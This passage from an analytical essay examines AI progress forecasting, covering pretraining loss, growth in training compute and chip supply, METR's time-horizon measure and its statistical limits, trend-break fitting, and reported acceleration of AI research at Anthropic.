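Loss remains useful for forecasting what pretraining alone will deliver, and Kaplan uses it for that. Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, goes further in *Perplexity and Intelligence* (2026). He thinks that the other techniques mostly harness an intelligence that comes from learning to predict text. *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but* (Davidmanheim, 2026) quotes a passage in which Pachocki expects "further transformative capabilities" at a loss of about 0.68 to 0.7 but says he doesn't know what they will be. Davidmanheim also warns against comparing OpenAI's and Anthropic's losses directly, because Anthropic's models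 split text into more tokens per word, which lowers the loss per token without making the model any better.

Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, observes that OpenAI's loss barely moved between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, almost three years later. Someone who forecast AI progress from 2023 to 2025 using OpenAI's loss alone would have concluded that there was almost none. Since early 2026, however, the loss has fallen about seven times faster than before, as Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026) calculate in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*.

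### The 3.4-month doubling

Compute trends have a different weakness, because they depend on what companies decide to spend. In 2018 Dario Amodei and Danny Hernandez of OpenAI estimated the compute used to train the most demanding AI systems since 2012. They found that it had grown more than 300,000-fold between AlexNet, an image classifier, and AlphaGo Zero, which plays Go. At that rate compute doubles every 3.4 months and grows about 11.5-fold a year.

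The trend failed almost at once. AlphaGo Zero, from October 2017, took about 1.6 × 10²³ operations by OpenAI's estimate. If the trend had continued, the largest training runs would have used more than 500 times as much compute by the time GPT-3 came out some 31 months later. GPT-3 used about 3 × 10²³ operations, roughly twice as much as AlphaGo Zero. Part of the problem was that the trend line ended on AlphaGo Zero, an unusually large run for its time, which made the line too steep.

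Rising costs would have stopped the trend in any case. If a dollar buys 1.4 times as much computing each year, doubling every two years, then increasing the computing used 11.5 times a year requires about eight times the spending each year. A run that cost $1 million in the first year would cost about $35 billion in the sixth. Prices and budgets were enough to predict, without a theory of AI, that the trend would slow within a few years.

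Training runs have kept growing, but more slowly. Epoch AI estimates that the computing power used to train leading language models has grown about fivefold a year since 2020, with a 90% interval of four to six. Compounded over five years, that narrow interval widens to between about 1,000 and 7,800 times. The largest run Epoch AI lists, for xAI's 2025 model Grok 4, used about 5 × 10²⁶ operations.

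Individual companies don't follow the average closely. Before GPT-6 came out, Epoch AI reported that OpenAI's GPT-5 used less training compute than the earlier GPT-4.5. It expected GPT-6 to return to the old trend but gave reasons it might not, including a shortage of good training text. It also noted that "training compute" is hard to define. For example, if a large model writes training text for a smaller one, it isn't obvious whether the large model's compute should count toward the smaller model's total.

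### Chips, money and power

The supply of chips limits the growth of computing power. According to Bogaart and colleagues, the computing capacity of newly sold AI chips has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024, down from roughly sixfold in 2023. Epoch AI links the 2023 surge to the release of ChatGPT and GPT-4 and to Nvidia's H100 chip. A three-year extrapolation gives 216 times as much new capacity at the 2023 rate, but about 16 times as much at the later rate.

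Growth may be slowing further, but the evidence isn't statistically significant, and the apparent slowdown may reflect a gap between generations of chips. Nvidia has only recently begun shipping its next generation, Rubin. Quarterly figures can also jump for reasons largely unrelated to a trend. Broadcom, which makes Google's AI chips, for example, doubled the computing power it shipped from one quarter of 2026 to the next.

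The published trends don't fit together for long:

| What grows | Growth per year | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|
| Largest training runs, 2012–2017 | 11.5 times | 3.4 months |
| Training runs of leading language models since 2020 | 5 times | 5 months |
| Largest single data center since August 2024 | 3.3 times | 7 months |
| New chip capacity since 2024 | 2.5 times | 9 months |

A training run can't use more than all the chips in the world. If runs grow fivefold a year while total capacity grows 2.5-fold, a run's share of that capacity doubles every year. A run that takes 1% of the world's capacity today would need all of it in less than seven years. Unless runs last much longer, their growth rate has to fall to that of the chip supply well before then, and other uses of the chips will make it fall sooner.

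Training runs would outgrow individual sites even sooner. Epoch AI estimates that Amazon's New Carlisle data center, built for Anthropic, has the computing power of about 700,000 H100 chips, cost about $35 billion and draws about 1.1 gigawatts. An H100 does about 10¹⁵ operations a second, so at a third of full speed the site would do about 1.8 × 10²⁷ operations in 90 days. That is less than four times the computation used to train Grok 4, and training runs growing fivefold a year would grow by that much in about ten months. Larger sites are on the way, but Epoch AI finds that the record for the largest has doubled every seven months since August 2024, which is slower than the growth in training runs.

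Money is also a constraint. By June 2026, Epoch AI's *AI data centers* showed five large companies (Microsoft, Amazon, Alphabet, Meta and Oracle) on course to spend more on equipment and buildings in the third quarter than their businesses brought in as cash. After that, they would have to borrow, sell shares or cut other spending. Growth would then depend on how much lenders and shareholders expect to earn from AI, though this doesn't set a date when growth will stop. Those expectations can change in a month.

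AI computing already draws tens of gigawatts, about as much as New York state. If it draws 30 gigawatts now, capacity keeps growing 2.5-fold a year, and new chips do 1.4 times as much work per watt each year, AI would need about 540 gigawatts in five years, more than the average electricity use of the United States. Power plants and grid connections take years to build, so this limit is easier to predict than the financial one.

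Text is also scarcer than it was. Under the 20-token rule, the amount of text needed grows with the square root of compute, so a run of 5 × 10²⁶ operations needs about 41 trillion tokens, almost 30 times what Chinchilla used. Epoch AI also lists a shortage of good tasks for reinforcement learning as a possible constraint.

These limits give ranges rather than dates for a slowdown. Under the scaling law, slower growth in compute would have only a modest effect on the loss, which falls by 7.7% a year if compute grows five times a year and by 4.5% if it grows 2.5 times a year.

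### Frontier models with less compute

A slower supply of chips would matter most if better AI required ever larger training runs, but recent evidence from Anthropic makes that less likely. On 4 December 2026, Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish said that most of the Claude models the company released that year took fewer than 10²⁶ operations to train. IT之家's *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026), a Chinese news report, adds that these include some of the models that pushed the limits of AI ability, and that some used considerably less. The news came from two of the people most associated with the importance of compute, since McCandlish and Jared Kaplan led the scaling-law research of 2020.

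Grok 4 took five times as much compute in 2025. If the largest runs had grown fivefold a year from there, they would have reached about 5 × 10²⁷ operations by December 2026, about 50 times McCandlish's figure. *backslashN's Shortform* (2026), a post on the forum LessWrong, notes that this figure includes reinforcement learning as well as pretraining. A commenter points out that "most" leaves room for exceptions, and that Anthropic's largest models, Mythos and Fable, may well have used more.

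This is consistent with the scaling law, which describes what happens when researchers add compute and keep their methods the same. Better methods move the whole line down. If a new technique reaches the same loss with a tenth of the compute, it lowers C₀ tenfold, and the model gains as much as it would from ten times the compute. McCandlish credits much of the recent progress to improvements of this kind. Since AI now does a growing share of the research that produces them, he thinks progress could speed up even without much larger training runs.

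According to 机器之心, Kaplan attributes most of the growth in ability to the rapid improvement of algorithms in the past few years. He thinks a developer might stay at the frontier without using more than 10²⁶ operations in a single training run. He still calls compute perhaps the most important resource in AI research, because companies need enormous amounts of it for experiments, producing training text and reinforcement learning. Growth in chip sales may therefore still drive progress, but through research that doesn't appear in records of training runs.

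The figure 10²⁶ also appears in California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act, which use it to decide which models count as frontier models and which safety duties apply. McCandlish said that a threshold at that level can miss capable models, and since June 2026 Anthropic has recommended lowering it to 10²⁵. The lawmakers made the same bridge assumption as many forecasters, that a model's training compute is a fair guide to what it can do. Training compute was a poor guide for the Claude models of 2026, and a lower threshold will stay useful only until methods improve by another factor of ten.

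## What the axis measures: the length of tasks AI can complete

Training compute and pretraining loss are poor guides to what an AI system can do. METR instead tests AI systems directly on tasks and reports the result as a time horizon, measured in human working time. Much of the appeal of this unit is that anyone can picture a two-hour task. But it also makes every point on METR's chart depend on how fast people work, which METR has only estimated for most of the longest tasks.

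### From timed tasks to a doubling time

Kwa, West and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks*, the first version of METR's paper, set out the method in five steps:

1. METR collects tasks that a program can score. The first suite had 170. Sixty-six of them take a person between a second and half a minute, and the others take between a minute and about 30 hours.
2. Skilled people attempt the tasks against the clock. A task's length is the geometric mean of the successful times.
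3. Each AI attempts each task about eight times, and a program marks every run as a success or a failure.
4. For each AI, METR fits a curve of success against the logarithm of human time and reads off the length at which success is 50%.
5. METR plots these lengths against the AIs' release dates on a logarithmic axis and fits a straight line.

The shortest tasks are single decisions, such as picking the shell script out of four file names, which takes three seconds. Looking up a fact on Wikipedia takes a minute, and writing a script to convert data from one format to another takes 56 minutes. One eight-hour task requires a 30-fold speedup of a program that tests trading strategies.

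METR used more than 800 human attempts, totaling 2,529 hours, to measure how long tasks take. The people had about five years of relevant experience on average. METR combined their times using the geometric mean, which for two times is the square root of their product. The geometric mean of one hour and four hours is two hours, while the ordinary average is two and a half. Thomas Kwa estimates in a January 2026 METR note on limitations that ordinary averages would have made the measured task lengths about 25% longer.

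The curve in the fourth step is

p = σ(β × (log h − log t))

where p is the chance that the AI succeeds and t is the human time for the task. The function σ(x) = 1/(1 + e^(−x)) turns any number into one between 0 and 1. METR fits h and β separately for each AI. When t equals h, the bracket is zero and p is one half, so h is the 50% time horizon. β sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer.

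Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which Anthropic released in February 2025, had a 50% horizon of 59 minutes and an 80% horizon of about 15 minutes. For p to be 0.8, β × ln(59/15) has to equal ln 4. Those logarithms are 1.37 and 1.39, so β is very close to 1, and the formula simplifies to p = h/(h + t):

| Human time | 1 minute | 15 minutes | 59 minutes | 4 hours | 8 hours |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chance of success | 98% | 80% | 50% | 20% | 11% |

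On the same curve, success reaches 99% only for tasks of about 36 seconds. METR doesn't report 99% horizons. Kwa estimates that measuring them would require around 300 varied tasks in each length range, with almost no faulty ones. If 2% of the tasks were broken, no AI could reach 99%, so every 99% horizon would be zero.

The 80% horizon is not independent evidence, because it comes from the same two-parameter curve as the 50% horizon. If an AI improves only on very long tasks, the fitted curve flattens and the 80% horizon can fall.

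A 50% horizon is also an average over tasks. METR lists GPT-5's as 2 hours and 17 minutes on its measurements page. Of the tasks between 90 minutes and three hours long, GPT-5 succeeded every time on about a third, failed every time on another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

The line fitted to the first set of horizons gave a doubling time of 212 days, with a 95% interval of 171 to 249. METR gets such intervals by bootstrapping, which means randomly resampling its own tasks and runs 10,000 times and recording how much the estimate varies. An easy sample of tasks raises every AI's horizon together, so the slope is more reliable than any single AI's horizon.

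### Whose minutes

An AI with a two-hour horizon can complete tasks that would take a person about two hours. The AI usually finishes them much sooner.

How much labour a horizon represents depends on who is timed. Kwa and colleagues gave some of METR's own software problems both to outside contractors and to the people who maintained the software, and the contractors took 5 to 18 times as long. The AIs did about as well as their horizons implied when METR used the contractors' times, and worse when it used the maintainers'. If METR had timed maintainers on every task, every horizon might be 5 to 18 times shorter. That is 2.3 to 4.2 doublings, so at one doubling every seven months, AIs would reach any given horizon 16 to 29 months later. The slope would stay the same if the ratio between the two groups' times is the same for short and long tasks, but METR's sample is too small to show whether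 it is.

Horizons differ even more between kinds of work. Kwa estimates that they are about as long in mathematics as in software, but 40 to 100 times shorter for tasks that involve operating a computer by sight. Claude Sonnet 4.5 had a horizon of only about two minutes for making coffee in a real kitchen. In a set of paid freelance coding jobs that OpenAI compiled, a job's price did not predict whether AI would succeed, although price should reflect how long the job takes. Kwa writes that he still doesn't know why.

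METR also scored its longer tasks on sixteen kinds of "messiness", such as an unclear goal or the need to coordinate with others in real time. Each additional kind lowered the success rate by about 8 percentage points, after adjusting for task length. The tasks had 3.2 of the sixteen on average and never more than 8, whereas METR would score writing a good research paper at between 9 and 15. METR found that success rose about as fast on the messier tasks as on the cleaner ones, but its tasks can't show whether this holds for work with more than 8 kinds of messiness. Naam (2026) points out in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* that horizons on real work inside OpenAI and Google are many times shorter than METR's chart suggests.

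### New tasks, new slope

METR enlarged the suite in January 2026. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) lists 73 new tasks, 15 removed and 53 revised, for a total of 228. The number that take a person eight hours or more went from 14 to 31. The nearly unchanged long-run doubling time rests partly on old data, because METR had not rerun any AI from before 2023. It carried over the old values for GPT-2, GPT-3 and GPT-3.5, so both lines start from the same three points. Over shorter periods the two suites disagree:

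| AIs released | Doubling time, old suite | Doubling time, new suite |
|---|---|---|
| Since 2019 | 196 days | 197 days (with three old values) |
| Since 2023 | 165 days | 131 days |
| Since 2024 | 109 days | 89 days |

The slope changed because the new tasks lowered the horizons of older AIs and raised those of newer ones. The horizon of the November 2023 version of GPT-4 dropped from 8.5 minutes to 3.6, while that of Claude Opus 4.5, from late 2025, rose from 289 minutes to 320. Between the two AIs, the horizon doubled 5.1 times on the old tasks and 6.5 times on the new ones. They came out a little over two years apart, so the average doubling time was 4.8 months on the old tasks and 3.8 months on the new ones.

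METR thinks the new tasks probably have a slightly different mix of difficulty, which it calls a natural result of updating the pool without rigid selection criteria. It also moved its tests to different software, but that made little difference. METR considers the new suite better, and it probably is. But a reasonable change of tasks changed the estimated doubling time for the period since 2023 by a fifth, so forecasters should not treat that estimate as any more precise.

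The November 2026 update by Kinniment and colleagues changed the tasks again. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026), citing reporting by The Information, says that frontier AIs such as OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra can now complete tasks that take a person about a working week, and that the length of tasks they can complete doubles roughly every 3.6 months.

The November doubling time of 3.6 months, or about 110 days, lies between the January suite's figures for AIs since 2023 and since 2024. Most of the drop from the seven months reported in March 2025 had therefore already appeared by January, and it came partly from looking at a shorter period and partly from changing the tasks. The November figure is good evidence that the fast pace continued through 2026, but weak evidence that it increased.

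Newsroom America reports that AIs did worse than people at one of the update's open-ended tasks, grading philosophical arguments. Reinforcement learning has brought its largest gains in coding and mathematics, where a program can check the answer, so a suite of only such tasks may favour the skills that AI companies find easiest to train. Kwa makes the same point about METR's own tasks, arguing that anything a program can grade can also be used for training, and that METR would have to make its tasks more realistic than the companies' training exercises to avoid overestimating performance on real work.

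### A flat stretch between 2 and 30 minutes

METR's straight line shows that horizons keep doubling. Whether AIs improve by the same amount with each doubling depends on how much harder a task gets for an AI when it takes a person ten times as long.

METR's formula assumes that difficulty rises in a straight line with the logarithm of human time. Nguyen and Fithian tested this on 228 tasks and 26 AIs with item-response theory, a method that designers of school exams use. It gives each AI one number for ability and each task one number for difficulty, and the chance of success depends on the gap between them. They then fitted a flexible curve to the relation between difficulty and human time instead of assuming a straight line.

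The relation was nearly flat between 2 and 30 minutes and close to straight elsewhere. For an AI, a task that takes a person half an hour is hardly more difficult than one that takes two or three minutes. Going from a 3-minute to a 30-minute horizon is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases and cover the same distance on the chart. The bent relation also predicted results on tasks left out of the fit better than METR's formula on all twelve scores Nguyen and Fithian calculated. The gains were largest for AIs with horizons of 2 to 15 minutes, and for the strongest AIs the two methods gave nearly the same answer.

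Where an AI's success rate falls slowly as tasks get longer, a small improvement moves the horizon a long way. Suppose an AI succeeds at 55% of two-minute tasks and 45% of thirty-minute ones, with a steady decline between them on the logarithmic scale. Its 50% point is at about 8 minutes. If it gets 5 percentage points better at every length, the 50% point moves to 30 minutes, nearly two doublings. A slightly harder set of tasks has the opposite effect, which probably partly explains why GPT-4's horizon fell by more than half when METR changed its suite.

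Nguyen and Fithian also plotted their ability numbers, instead of the horizons, against release date. Once rescaled to match METR's original chart, the result was almost identical to it (R² = 0.996), so the flat stretch isn't what makes the trend straight. The agreement also suggests that METR's chart may work better as a chart of general ability on these tasks than of time, since the horizons that Nguyen and Fithian consider more accurate fit it less closely.

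Lewis argues that test scores can rank AIs but can't show how far apart they are, and ability numbers don't fully resolve this objection. One unit on the ability scale means a fixed change in the odds of success on METR's tasks, and nobody has shown that equal changes in those odds represent equal differences in capability.

The same problem could return for longer tasks. The longest tasks in Nguyen and Fithian's data take a person about 30 hours, and they see no reason why difficulty should keep rising in a straight line beyond that. If it levels off, horizons will rise sharply even if AIs improve only a little. If it rises faster, horizons will stall even if AIs keep improving at the same pace.

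### Times that nobody measured

People did not complete every task often enough for METR to time it. In the first suite, METR's researchers estimated the times for 21 of the 169 tasks themselves. In the January 2026 suite, experts estimated the times for 29% of all tasks, including 26 of the 31 that take eight hours or more. The newest points on the chart depend most on those 31 tasks.

Random errors in the estimated human times matter little, because the tasks differ in length by a factor of about 10,000. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, reran the analysis with the uncertainty about human times included, and the doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation. The horizons were less stable. Counting failed human attempts, which METR leaves out, raised them by 28% to 47%. If all the human times were too long or too short by the typical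 difference between one person and another, the horizons would change by a factor of 2.3.

A mistake that grows or shrinks with the length of the task is more serious, because it changes the slope of the trend line. Kwa and colleagues found an example when they applied their method to SWE-bench Verified, a public set of coding problems for which annotators had estimated how long people would take. For AIs released in 2024, the doubling time was about 70 days, compared with 104 days on METR's own tasks. The annotators had underestimated how long people need for the easiest problems, which made the weaker AIs look worse than they were and progress look faster.

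Nobody can rule out a similar tilt among METR's longest tasks, and it would affect recent trends most. If Claude Opus 4.5's horizon were 160 minutes instead of 320, the average doubling time since GPT-2, calculated from the endpoints alone, would rise only from about 6.1 months to 6.6. Since the November 2023 version of GPT-4, it would rise from 3.8 months to 4.5. Kwa credits the economist Tom Cunningham with pointing out that such an error could make METR misjudge the acceleration in 2025. ErnestScribbler suggests that stronger people may have attempted the harder tasks, another possible tilt that outsiders can't check without more of METR's data.

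### Running out of long tasks

The error bars widened as AIs improved. METR first reported a horizon of 4 hours 49 minutes for Claude Opus 4.5, with a 95% interval from 1 hour 49 minutes to 20 hours 25 minutes. Kwa says he has no idea whether the true figure is 3.5 hours or 6.5. The larger task suite narrowed the interval for Opus 4.5 to between about 3 and 12 hours. In February 2026, Claude Opus 4.6 had a horizon of about 12 hours, with an interval from 5.3 to 66 hours. The top of that interval is 3.6 doublings above the bottom, which is more than a year of progress even at the fast pace since 2023.

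The intervals widen because METR estimates an AI's horizon from the point at which it starts to fail, and an AI that solves almost every task in the suite has few failures to show where that point is. Repeating tasks adds little information. Nguyen and Fithian found that AIs got the same result on every run in 83% of cases, while METR's basic formula would predict about 60%. Only new long tasks would add much, and they are expensive to write and time. METR's *February 2026 progress report* (2026) notes that most of the tasks behind the original calculation took people eight hours or less.

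In March 2026 METR also corrected a smaller problem that affected its published figures, a mistake in its regularization, which is a part of the fitting procedure that keeps parameters from taking extreme values. With error bars this wide, differences of 10% or 20% between two AIs mean very little, and Kwa thinks they aren't worth caring about. He defends the chart because horizons have grown by several powers of ten, so even crude estimates are enough to measure the long-run slope. This argument is convincing for the period since 2019, but over one or two years the errors are large compared with the growth.

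### Whether the curve has already turned

In *Are AI Capabilities Increasing Exponentially?*, Ge, Bastani and Bastani argued in February 2026 that METR's data support a plateau about as well as an exponential. They fitted a logistic curve to the horizons of 15 leading AIs, from GPT-2 to GPT-5.1 Codex Max of November 2025. The curve's inflection point, where growth begins to slow, fell on 6 June 2025. The average squared error was 27 for their curve and 340 for METR's exponential.

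The comparison favours the logistic curve for reasons that have little to do with its shape. The logistic has three free parameters and the exponential has two. Ge and colleagues also measured errors in minutes, on the same AIs they had fitted the curve to, so only the newest AIs count for much. If a curve gives GPT-4 a horizon of 10.8 minutes when the measured value is 5.4, it is wrong by a factor of two and adds 29 to the total of squared errors. If it gives GPT-5.1 Codex Max 190 minutes when the measured value is 173, it is wrong by 10% and adds 289. The logistic fit therefore depends mostly on the few AIs released from late 2024 onwards, and a curve with three parameters can fit so few points closely. METR fitted its line to the logarithms of the horizons, so an error of a factor of two counts the same for every AI.

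The logistic curve predicts a ceiling, which later data can test. A logistic curve reaches half its ceiling at its inflection point, here 6 June 2025. The AIs released on either side of that date, o3 and Grok 4, had horizons of 94 and 109 minutes on the old tasks, so the ceiling is roughly 200 minutes.

The curve's ceiling was about 200 minutes, roughly a twelfth of a working week. Claude Opus 4.5 was already above it, at 289 minutes on the same tasks. METR published that figure in December 2025, seven weeks before the date of Ge and colleagues' paper, but their data ended with an earlier AI. The error bar included 200 minutes, so this result alone didn't refute the curve. Claude Opus 4.6's result did, since even the low end of its interval was above five hours. METR had changed the tasks by then, but the change had raised recent horizons by only 7% to 55%, too little to account for the difference.

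Ge and colleagues wrote that continued exponential growth was plausible and that they offered the curve to show how fragile such forecasts are, not as a forecast itself. They also proposed a second model, which multiplies two logistic curves. One represents the basic ability of language models, with an inflection point in November 2024. The other represents reasoning, the trained ability to work through a problem in many steps, with an inflection point in June 2026. In this model, a new technique can keep overall growth going after an older one levels off, and growth ends when no new technique arrives. The general idea is reasonable, but the data don't determine the dates. The second inflection point has also passed, and according to Faisal's report, horizons were still doubling about every 3.6 months in November.

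METR rejects the logistic curve because it sees no slowdown, and before an S-curve starts to slow, small changes in the data lead to very different estimates of its ceiling. METR's 2025 comparison found that an exponential fitted much better than a straight line or a hyperbola.

Kwa's note nonetheless gives an argument for eventual growth faster than exponential. An AI that could do any task a person can do, however long, would have an infinite horizon, and to reach infinity the curve must at some point rise faster than an exponential. An infinite horizon is possible, unlike an infinite population, because the horizon is only the task length at which an AI's success rate falls to one half. If an AI succeeds more than half the time at every length, its horizon is infinite without any physical quantity being infinite. METR's measure could therefore have a finite-time singularity, though Kwa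 says there is little data on how sharply the curve will bend.

### Forecasts made before the data

Some forecasters published estimates of METR's next values before METR had measured them. In August 2025, ryan_greenblatt (2025) looked back in *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)* at a fast scenario that he had thought was supported by reasonably compelling arguments. In that scenario, AIs would have had an eight-hour horizon by then. GPT-5, released that month, had a horizon of a little over two hours. METR first measured a horizon well above eight hours half a year later, for Claude Opus 4.6.

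Ajeya Cotra, who now works at METR, made the opposite mistake and underestimated progress. On 14 January 2026, when the longest horizon was about five hours, she forecast a median of 24 hours for the end of the year, with a 20th percentile of 15 hours and an 80th of 40. The long-run trend pointed to a little under 20 hours, but she had raised her median because recent progress looked faster. By early March she considered the forecast much too conservative, as she explains in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026). She based this on the 12-hour estimate for Claude Opus 4.6 and on results for individual tasks. The suite had 19 software tasks that METR estimated would take people more than eight hours, and Cotra reports that the AI solved 14 of them at least some of the time. She no longer found it plausible that AI agents would fail half the time at 24-hour tasks after ten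 more months of such progress.

In November, METR reported a horizon of about a working week. That is close to Cotra's 80th percentile, so she had given roughly a one-in-five chance to a horizon at least that long. Her median missed mildly, but it was closer than the long-run trend line.

In early 2026, *METR time horizons now 10x year*, a LessWrong post, forecast that the fast pace would probably slow in 2026 or 2027. Its reason was that companies were rapidly increasing the share of their compute used for reinforcement learning, and that share can't keep rising once it is large. METR's November figures showed no clear sign of a slowdown, but the forecast period has another year left.

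Scoring any of these forecasts is awkward because METR changed the test. METR warned in May that its old suite was unreliable above 16 hours, and the November values come from the new one. An informal poll about the horizon at the end of 2026 avoided this problem, because METR staff were asked to forecast only for the case in which METR still reported a comparable measure.

A forecaster who wanted to avoid judgment altogether could have started from Claude Opus 4.5's 320 minutes and extended one of METR's published doubling times by a year:

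| Doubling time taken from | Days | Horizon one year later |
|---|---|---|
| AIs since 2019 | 196 | 19 hours |
| AIs since 2023 | 131 | 37 hours |
| AIs since 2024 | 89 | 92 hours |

The figure in the middle row is close to a working week. METR's January post included all three doubling times but gave no rule for choosing among them.

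## Deciding afterwards that a trend has changed speed

METR's three doubling times, 196, 131 and 89 days, come from the same chart, measured from three different starting years. Someone who prefers a later start is claiming a trend break, a date after which the old slope no longer applies. In November and December 2026 researchers made several such claims about Anthropic's and OpenAI's models, and many forecasters then brought forward their dates for advanced AI. Each of these claims depends on someone looking at the data and then choosing where the line bends.

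### Fitting a hinge

The usual method fits two straight lines that meet at the break, a shape known as a hinge:

y = a + b·t + c·max(0, t − τ)

Here t is the date and y is the measured quantity. The slope is b up to the break date τ and b + c after it, so c is the change of speed. For any fixed τ, ordinary line-fitting gives a, b and c, so a computer tries many values of τ and keeps the one with the smallest errors. The hinge has four free parameters, two more than a straight line.

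A standard test then calculates how often random scatter around a steady trend would produce a c as large as the fitted one. At the usual 5% level, the test will wrongly find a change in a steady trend one time in twenty. That rate applies only if the researcher chose τ before seeing the data. If the researcher instead tries ten break dates, and the ten tests are independent, the chance of at least one false alarm is 1 − 0.95¹⁰, or about 40%. In practice the tests overlap, because moving the break from March to May leaves most models on the same side of it, so the true rate is between 5% and 40%.

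The statistician Robert Davies pointed out that the standard theory doesn't apply to a search for a break date, because the date has no meaning if the trend never changed. He derived an upper limit on the false-alarm rate for the best break in a range of dates. In 1993 the econometrician Donald Andrews calculated how much stronger the evidence has to be. When one coefficient could change anywhere in the middle 70% of the data, the estimated change has to be about 2.9 standard errors from zero instead of 2. His tables assume data without a trend, so a chart of AI progress needs its own cutoff. A researcher can get one by simulating thousands of series with a steady trend and the same dates and scatter, then searching each for its best break.

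Fitting a hinge can also make a single jump look like a lasting change of speed. Suppose ten quarterly measurements are 0, 1, 2, 3, 4, 5, 6, 7, 11 and 12. The series gains 1 every quarter except for the jump from 7 to 11. The best-fitting hinge puts the break just before the eighth measurement, with a slope of 1.0 before it and 2.5 after it, although the last two values are only 1 apart. It forecasts 15 one quarter after the last measurement and 20 three quarters after it. Two parallel lines with a step between them, which also have four free parameters, forecast 13 and 15.

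### The break of 2024

The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) draws on 37 tests, according to Todd in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* It uses item-response theory, the school-exam method that Nguyen and Fithian applied to METR's tasks. The online guide *Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI)* explains that this method puts models and tests on one scale, so a model can get a score without taking every test. This makes ECI useful for tracking long trends, since most individual tests become too easy within a few years.

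The best ECI score rose about twice as fast after 2024 as before it. According to Todd, Epoch AI dates the faster trend to early 2024. nostalgebraist (2024), in *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, a comment thread still in use in late 2026, dates it to the middle or end of 2024, when reasoning models arrived. OpenAI released the first of these in September 2024, so a break in early 2024 would have come before its supposed cause. A hinge fit is poorly suited to settling a difference of a few months. The slope rose by roughly eight points a year, which adds only two points in the first three months, and ordinary differences between models can hide that.

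Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (April 2026) took a better approach. It fitted eight kinds of curve, including a straight line, a hinge and a hyperbola, to earlier models' results on four measures of ability. It then scored each curve on how well it predicted later models' results, mainly up to six months ahead.

Three of the measures showed clear acceleration: ECI, METR's time horizons and an index of mathematics tests. Two separate lines, one for reasoning models and one for the others, described the data best. Reasoning models started higher and improved two to three times as fast. Sorting models by type removes the need to search for a break date, though Epoch AI acknowledges that the two groups are not cleanly separate. In the same few months, companies began using more computing power to answer each question and more reinforcement learning in training. Several other accelerating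 curves predicted nearly as well, so Epoch AI could not settle on an exact growth rate.

The fourth measure, an index built from a test called WeirdML, showed no acceleration. WeirdML gives a model five attempts to submit working code and no outside tools. Epoch AI suggests that recent training has not aimed at such conditions. It also had only about a year of WeirdML results from before reasoning models, which makes a break hard to detect. The other three measures consist mostly of programming and mathematics, where a program can check the answers. The 2024 break is therefore well supported for work of that kind but uncertain elsewhere.

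### Anthropic at twice its old speed

In May 2026 Todd thought AI was making researchers noticeably more productive, but probably not enough to speed up progress a great deal. Six months later, METR concluded that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. METR would not have been surprised by a true figure of 1.3 or 3 times. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) describes how METR staff spent eleven weeks on the question, with access to internal data and about fifteen interviews.

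The main public evidence is AECI, Anthropic's own version of ECI. METR estimated that AECI scores had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% interval of 1.5 to 2.8. That interval reflects only the scatter of the points under one way of fitting the lines. Under other reasonable analyses, the estimate ranged from 1.1 to 2.9. With models from all developers included, it was 1.4. METR offered two explanations for this lower figure. Anthropic's early scores may have been too low, which would exaggerate the later speed-up, or Anthropic may tune its models to benchmarks less than other companies do.

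METR guessed that AI accounted for about 80% of the current acceleration, and it was confident that faster growth in training compute was not the cause. Outsiders can't check either judgment because Anthropic redacted "a majority of the evidence we found most informative", according to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). Anthropic said it did this because the information could speed up other developers. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, notes that the METR team had not expected a substantial acceleration, which makes it less likely that they found one because they were looking for it.

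The exact multiple matters because Anthropic's safety policy contains a threshold for "dramatically accelerated progress due to AI". Cotra (2026) explains in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* that progress must be twice as fast as the fastest sustained rate from before AI contributed much, and AI must be a plausible cause. She thinks Anthropic has already crossed the threshold. In the filing for its share sale, Anthropic stated only that it "may imminently meet" it. An estimate of 1.9 can't settle which is right, especially when other analyses give anything from 1.1 to 2.9. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR found it plausible that Anthropic's models of July 2026 had crossed a separate early-warning threshold.

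### AI speeding up its own development

Cotra's argument that AI is the cause starts from how much help researchers would need. Progress comes from training compute and from better methods, and their growth rates add. Call the rate from compute g and the rate from methods s. If g stays fixed and total progress doubles, methods have to improve at a rate of

2(g + s) − g = g + 2s

which is 2 + g/s times the old rate s. If methods supply between half and two thirds of progress, that is 2.5 to 3 times the old rate. Cotra allows for 2 to 3 times, because the size of the speed-up and AI's share of it are uncertain.

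Researchers also need computing power for experiments. Cotra assumes that research output grows with the square roots of labour and experimental compute. To make methods improve two to three times faster without extra compute, effective labour has to rise four- to ninefold. Good ideas also run out sooner at the faster pace, so she puts the increase at roughly tenfold. Anthropic's staff informally report about twelvefold. This agreement is weak support, because both figures are rough and she takes METR's doubling as given.

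If AI help is the reason, the speed-up should feed on itself, since better models make researchers faster still. Other companies that rely heavily on AI should also be speeding up. Google DeepMind reported in October that it was not speeding up, according to the news site Decrypt. Its internal capability index had risen at a steady rate even though AI wrote most of its production code, and people still had to steer or contribute to about 88% of code changes. In an interview that The News International published on 29 November, Koray Kavukcuoglu of Google DeepMind described AI helping to build its successors as a major factor in the laboratory's recent gains. Both statements could be true if the speed-up came late in the year, but the only public numbers so far are from October.

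### A delayed speed-up, or a jump

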